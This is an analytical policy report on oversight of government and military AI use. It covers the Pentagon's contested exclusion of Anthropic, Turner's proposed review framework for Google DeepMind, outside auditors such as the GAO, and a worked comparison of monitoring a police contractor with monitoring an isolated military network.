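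On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority said that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, in keeping with the words around it, and warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

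The rulings can be reconciled on the wording of the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive. They conflict more directly on why the government acted. The California court viewed this as retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit viewed it as a contract dispute and found no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes such requests as generally unlikely to succeed, but gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to deny the request, which was still pending at that point.

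For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ban's reach is less certain. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted in October that the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

### What a provider risks by asking

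A provider that suspects a breach will usually start by asking the customer what happened. The California court said that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or insisting on its terms. But according to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit found the Pentagon's fears reasonable partly because of evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

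The evidence about that incident is thin. The California court noted that the record did not show whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. It also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The government still included the executive's ambiguous remark to another contractor in its case for excluding the company.

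Asking about a suspicious project could be expensive for a provider. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Suppose another provider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that asking will lead to an exclusion costing $2 billion. The expected cost of asking is then $100 million, or half the maximum value of each company's 2025 agreement. An exclusion under the 2018 law alone might cost much less, because that law does not stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on other work. Even so, a provider with only a weak suspicion would have good reason not to ask.

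A provider that cannot see a customer's requests can still train the model to refuse forbidden ones, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated that kind of training as manipulation. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the ruling could reach any supplier that can push software updates or cut off service for non-payment. On that reading, it could also reach OpenAI, which runs and updates the classifiers on its Pentagon service and can stop supplying it. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement and may never object to it, but the government could later cite those features, which let OpenAI check on its customer, as a risk.

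Neither ruling bars a provider from putting usage restrictions in a contract or requires the Pentagon to accept them. A provider can reduce its exposure by agreeing in advance who may ask questions, through which office, and how quickly the customer must answer, so that questions are treated as a routine part of the contract rather than a sign of hostility. The provider would be safer still if the questions came from a cleared reviewer whom both sides had accepted before anyone suspected a breach.

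## Put together an arrangement for an AI deployer

In March 2026, while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon, Turner, a researcher at Google's AI unit, Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page framework for limiting and checking how governments use a company's models. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains the thinking behind it. He pitched the framework to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and then to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received an assessment. Google signed a deal for classified work in April, and he resigned in June. A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*.

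### Turner's framework

The framework covers AI supplied to armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and other government bodies with power to watch, detain or use force. It bars a model from helping to select and attack targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. It also bars a model from turning bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody has individually identified as subjects of an investigation.

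The limit on profiling would close a gap in the police clause, under which an officer could sign a case file naming everyone in the street. Turner's wording requires facts particular to each person, and those facts cannot come from the model's output. The police therefore could not profile someone first and then use the profile as their reason. A reviewer would have to judge whether the facts are good enough, though, which is harder than checking for a signature.

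The framework requires a federal judge's approval before anyone analyses an individual in the United States, but elsewhere it exempts named people covered by a legal authorisation under local law. The drafting needs to make clear which passage prevails, because a police force that gets its warrants from state judges would need to know.

The framework allows the riskiest uses only where the provider can check them, so it sorts installations into three tiers.

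| Tier | Where the model runs | What the provider can do | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's cloud | Monitor, update and suspend | All uses within the two limits |
| 2 | The customer's building, with a permanent connection to the provider | Monitor, update and suspend | All uses within the two limits |
| 3 | An isolated network | Choose the model and refuse to renew a 12-month licence | Translation, maintenance planning and similar tasks |

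In tier 3, the provider would supply a model built for one task and remove its other abilities as far as possible. A customer who has the weights might be able to train those abilities back in, so Turner asks only that this not be worthwhile for a customer who could get a general model elsewhere.

In the other two tiers, the provider would collect usage telemetry (automatically collected data on how customers use the model) and look for patterns that suggest forbidden targeting or profiling. It would also need the technical ability to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to suspend a customer, because Turner expected strong resistance to a suspension during a military operation. They could restrict a single feature instead if a full suspension would put people in danger. But if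 the customer obstructed the monitoring, the provider would have to suspend the service within 15 days.

A review body of seven senior staff would assess the contracts. The chief scientist would appoint at least four members from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. Two or three would hold top-secret clearances. These members would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary, such as whether a system leaves people enough time to judge each target. Turner wanted most members to have no clearance, so that secrecy rules would not bind the whole body. If the members doubted a summary, they could vote to have another cleared person write a second one.

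The body would mostly give advice. Its one binding power would be to block changes that weakened the monitoring, because all the other oversight depends on that monitoring. The chief scientist or chief executive could override any other finding but would have to explain why in writing. All the company's AI staff would get a yearly report of how many findings the leaders had overridden. Anyone assigned to a project could ask whether the leaders had overridden a finding about it and, if they had, refuse to work on it.

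Turner designed much of this with the opposition he expected in mind. He thought Google's cloud division would push deals through any loophole, so he drafted the limits tightly. He also gave the division two of the seven seats and kept reviews short, normally to ten working days. A company lawyer would attend the body's meetings to make its deliberations privileged, so that an opponent in a lawsuit generally could not obtain them. Turner also included terms he was prepared to give up in negotiations, such as the body's right to take a finding to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

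The yearly count of overrides was a response to Google's decision in 2025 to drop its 2018 prohibitions on using AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. Under the framework, leaders who wanted to dissolve the review body would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

### Where the framework is weak

The review body's members would work for the company whose contracts they judged, and the chief scientist could remove any of them by giving a written explanation. Turner calls the chief scientist the framework's "single root of trust". Dean, who held that post, left in August 2026 to start his own company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If the chief scientist leaves, the framework passes the post's powers to the body's chair. This would protect the body from a hostile successor, but it would also let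 the chair appoint the other members.

The body would also be small. Each member would spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, which adds up to at least 1.4 full-time people, supported by at least four staff. The body would be responsible for contracts with governments at every level, from the Pentagon to a town's police force. If it didn't finish a review in time, the contract could go ahead.

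The main penalty for ignoring the body would be embarrassment in front of employees, and it is unclear how much that would matter. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find targets, after thousands of employees protested. In April 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter opposing classified work, but Google signed the deal anyway.

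Privilege would protect the company at the expense of the people it may have harmed. A resident who sued over illegal profiling could not read a finding that the company had known about it. Turner suggests the company could waive privilege when a finding helped its defence. This may not work, because courts often refuse to let a party rely on part of a privileged record and withhold the rest.

The customer must also agree to the terms. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused them and says that Google could then have declined the deal. Google's actual agreement commits it to modify its safety filters at the government's request, according to a post by Turner that Fortune (2026) quoted.

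A civilian agency might also object to the telemetry. In comments on a draft of the GSA's contract clause, EFF (2026) warned that the clause's "eyes off" terms could hinder routine safety checks by letting a vendor's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary.

Turner's framework calls for a "mutually agreed" neutral auditor to verify compliance, but doesn't specify who would pay the auditor, which records the auditor could read or who would receive the report. Because both sides must agree on the auditor, a customer that didn't want one could reject every candidate. The parties could prevent this by naming an outside body to choose the auditor if they hadn't agreed within, say, 30 days.

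### Reviewers outside the company

Several existing institutions could do the auditor's job, and some already have legal access to government secrets. The table describes the usual position in the US federal government.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it may see | Whom it may tell | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a large agency | The president, with the Senate's consent | The agency's records, including classified ones, with some exceptions | The agency's head and Congress | No |
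| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office | The president appoints its head, with the Senate's consent, for 15 years | Most agency records, but it cannot sue for those the president designates as foreign intelligence | Congress, and the public if the findings are unclassified | No |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The Chief Justice, from among federal judges | Mainly what the government submits | Mainly the government, with some reports to Congress | Yes, for surveillance that needs its approval |
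| Committee of Congress | The parties in each chamber | What it can obtain by request or subpoena | Congress, and sometimes the public | Only by persuading Congress to change the law or cut funding |
| Private cleared auditor | Whoever the contract names | What the contract and the government allow | Whoever the contract names | Only if the contract makes suspension follow from its findings |

An inspector general has the best access to the evidence but is not fully independent of the people under review. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. The defense secretary can also block the department's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

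The president cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, so the office is better placed to report unwelcome findings. Its reviews tend to come long after the events, as its work on arms exports showed, but Congress can require regular ones. The House's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the GAO to review the Navy's shipyard programme every year, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats. Congress could require a similar annual review of restrictions on military AI.

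The surveillance court is the only reviewer in the table that can refuse permission in advance. But it rules only on certain kinds of intelligence collection, and an agency that runs a model on location records it has bought may never need to apply. Ordinary courts can hear a wider range of cases but may never rule on the merits of a dispute like this. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, points out that it may be hard to find anyone with the right to sue before an autonomous weapon has attacked someone. Judges may also decline to rule because they consider the dispute political.

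Politics strongly affects how hard a congressional committee investigates. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. A committee led by the president's own party would have less reason to investigate, so it would be risky to make a committee the only reviewer.

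A private auditor may understand the models better than any of these institutions, but the government decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it. *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that company limits are mostly signals unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards support them. In September, the Federation also proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. The customer could then no longer reject every candidate, but the government could still refuse clearances.

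Any of these reviewers may also need records from private companies. According to Toh and Mullins, Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US military pays to use for choosing targets. A reviewer who sees only the Pentagon's records might miss part of what the system did.

The GAO seems the best choice for federal agencies if Congress gives it specialists and the right to access the companies' logs. It could hire private auditors for the technical work and rely on an inspector general for urgent complaints.

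### Logs and flags for overseers

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes changes that would give these reviewers more to work with:

- The government would log its use of AI comprehensively, and the logs would count as federal records.
- Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee.
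- Whistleblowers in national security would have better protection, especially when talking to Congress.
- The GAO would have more capacity to audit AI in national security.

Part of the argument is that officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly, as some South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. If a model does their work, fewer people will be able to object or report what happened. But Forethought notes that AI systems automatically create records that other AI systems can search.

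Treating the logs as federal records would help most where the provider stores nothing. A federal agency generally may not destroy federal records without the National Archives' approval, so the March requests would still exist when a journalist asked about them in June. But the agency would be keeping records of its own conduct, so the logs would still need protection against tampering. The rule also would not apply to state or local police.

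Flags would be harder to use. In the police example, software produced about 20,000 flags a month, of which 18 were real breaches. At that rate, each member of a 20-person committee would receive 1,000 flags a month. Staff with security clearances, perhaps at the GAO, would have to sort the flags first and send the committee only confirmed breaches and any refusals of access. The overseer should also control the flagging software, because an agency that chose what to flag could leave out conduct it wanted to hide.

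### Who should set the limits

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that the military's rules and policies cannot lie "in the hands of one private company" (quoted by Toh and Mullins). *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) rejects this view but sets out the case for it. Governments have legal duties to their citizens and exist to serve the public, while companies answer to shareholders. Voters can also remove a government, but not the head of an AI company.

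Allison-Hope and Levine reply that national laws can permit violations of human rights and that governments sometimes break their own laws. They add that a company that accepts "all lawful use" in the United States will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a more repressive government. These are good reasons for a company to decline some sales, but weaker reasons to let it supervise an army. The former CIA lawyer would also let companies review new uses and withdraw from bad ones, which is close to the power Michael objected to.

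Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, agrees that vendors should not settle these questions, but wants Congress and the courts to decide them rather than the Pentagon alone. Under an "any lawful use" contract, any remedy would come months or years after the disputed use.

Congress has made a start. The 2026 defence act sets up a Pentagon team to create rules for assessing AI models and approving their uses (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*). In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the next act that would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A House subcommittee proposed an incident-reporting programme with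 protected disclosures (Brown, *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD*). Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November, and the Senate draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival proposals.

If Congress sets a limit, a reviewer who answers to Congress can check it without giving any company a say in military policy, which largely answers Michael's objection. Congress would write the rule, and the GAO would report whether the military had followed it. The provider would only have to supply records and keep the monitoring running. That answer doesn't apply where Congress has set no limit, but a reviewer could still check any restriction the government accepted in a contract. Turner's framework allows for this change, since the company could retire either limit once Congress had passed an equivalent one with independent enforcement.

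### The completed police arrangement

The same division of work suits the police contractor. In this hypothetical arrangement, the state auditor, who reports to the state legislature, appoints a firm called Marlow Assurance as the reviewer.

1. **Restriction.** The provider and the contractor sign the six redrafted terms and add that a case file must state facts particular to each person it names. They publish the terms, and the contractor shows them to its staff every year.
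2. **Reviewer.** The contractor pays a year's fees into a fund held by the state auditor, who draws Marlow at random from an approved list for a two-year term. The contractor may not hire Marlow's staff or buy other services from the firm during that term or for three years afterwards.
3. **Records.** The model runs only on machines whose attested software logs each request before answering it. The contractor sends Marlow a signed tree head every hour. As in Turner's tier 2, the machines stay connected to the provider, which can switch off an account or the whole model. But the telemetry goes to Marlow, so the provider never reads a police request.
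4. **Access.** Marlow's staff pass police background checks and read the records at the contractor's premises. If a judge has sealed a case file, the contractor shows them the order, and Marlow reports what it could not check.
5. **Tests.** Marlow's software compares every request with the case files each night. Its staff read random and flagged samples each month, large enough to meet the licence's minimum chance of detection, and visit without warning in months that the auditor draws at random.
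6. **Back-checks.** Another firm re-examines a random 20 percent of Marlow's findings. A false clearance costs Marlow its bond and its place on the list, and the people who signed the report face personal penalties.
7. **Protected channel.** The state auditor runs the inbox for insiders and tells Marlow what to check, but not who reported it.
8. **Reporting.** The contractor has ten working days to answer a finding. Marlow then sends its assurance report to the provider, the police agency and the state auditor. The auditor publishes the question tested, the number of breaches and any refusals of access, and keeps the evidence under seal.
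9. **Consequence.** After a confirmed breach, the provider suspends the officer's account the same day, and the escrow agent releases a fixed sum. A third deliberate breach within a year suspends the unit. If the contractor keeps Marlow out for 15 days, the provider switches off the model. The person profiled receives a private notice once it would no longer endanger an investigation.

Suppose an officer looks up a suspect's neighbour on 4 March. The nightly comparison flags the search, and Marlow confirms the next day that no open case file names the neighbour. The contractor has until about 19 March to reply, and the officer can keep searching until then. The licence could shorten that period by letting Marlow ask for a temporary suspension when the record is unambiguous.

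The arrangement depends on the state auditor having legal authority to do this work, which may require a new law. Marlow also cannot detect a profile that the contractor builds on a machine the log doesn't cover, unless an insider reports it or a visit happens to uncover it.

### The same arrangement on an isolated military network

Now suppose the customer is a military agency that runs the model on a classified network with no connection to the provider.

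| Step | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restriction | The agency may offer only a promise to obey the law, and the terms may be secret | Much weaker |
| 2. Reviewer | The state auditor has no authority, and the government decides who gets a clearance | Fails unless Congress or the agency accepts a reviewer |
| 3. Records | The log can still run, but tree heads and telemetry cannot leave automatically, and the provider cannot switch off the model | The log works for a reviewer inside the network, but the switch fails |
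| 4. Access | The agency controls the building and can cite secrecy | Fails without a legal right of entry |
| 5. Tests | Software can still compare requests with authorisations | Works if a cleared reviewer runs it |
| 6. Back-checks | A second reviewer also needs clearance | Possible, but candidates will be scarce |
| 7. Protected channel | An ordinary inbox cannot receive classified details | Fails, so insiders must use an inspector general |
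| 8. Reporting | The provider and the public may receive only an unclassified summary | Partly fails |
| 9. Consequence | The provider cannot suspend accounts, and a fine would come from public funds | Fails |

The provider may appear to have more access than it does. Google managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", which normally means that customers send requests to the provider's computers. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the government's own network, where they answer requests without sending anything back to Google.

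Even a simple step like collecting the hourly tree heads becomes difficult. A tree head doesn't reveal what anyone asked, but it usually comes with the number of entries in the log. If new entries jumped from 10,000 to 50,000 a day, an enemy might guess that an operation was about to begin. The reviewer would therefore need to store the tree heads on a machine inside the network that the agency cannot alter.

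Losing the ability to switch the model off matters more. A licence that expired after a year would give the provider some control, but a military agency is unlikely to rely on a model that might stop working during a war. Even a clear contractual right to withdraw may fail. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

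Fines would have little effect on the agency either. The police contractor's owners lose money when the escrow agent pays out, but a military commander who breaks a restriction loses nothing when public money moves between accounts. The commander would care more about discipline, a critical report to Congress or a cut to the programme's budget.

Turner's framework would avoid these problems by ruling out the supply of a general model to such a network. If the government insists on having one, Congress would have to replace the missing steps by law. It could require the agency to keep the log, give cleared GAO staff a permanent right to inspect it, and withhold some of the programme's money whenever the agency refused them access. These duties belong in a statute because the Pentagon can set aside its own rules more easily than a statute. Its January 2026 strategy treats testing and other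 oversight steps as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, according to *Governance as a “Blocker”*.

The GAO could then tell a committee in a closed session that the agency had profiled 300 people without authorisation. The provider might learn only that the agency had broken the restriction, and the 300 people would learn nothing unless the committee or the agency decided to tell them.
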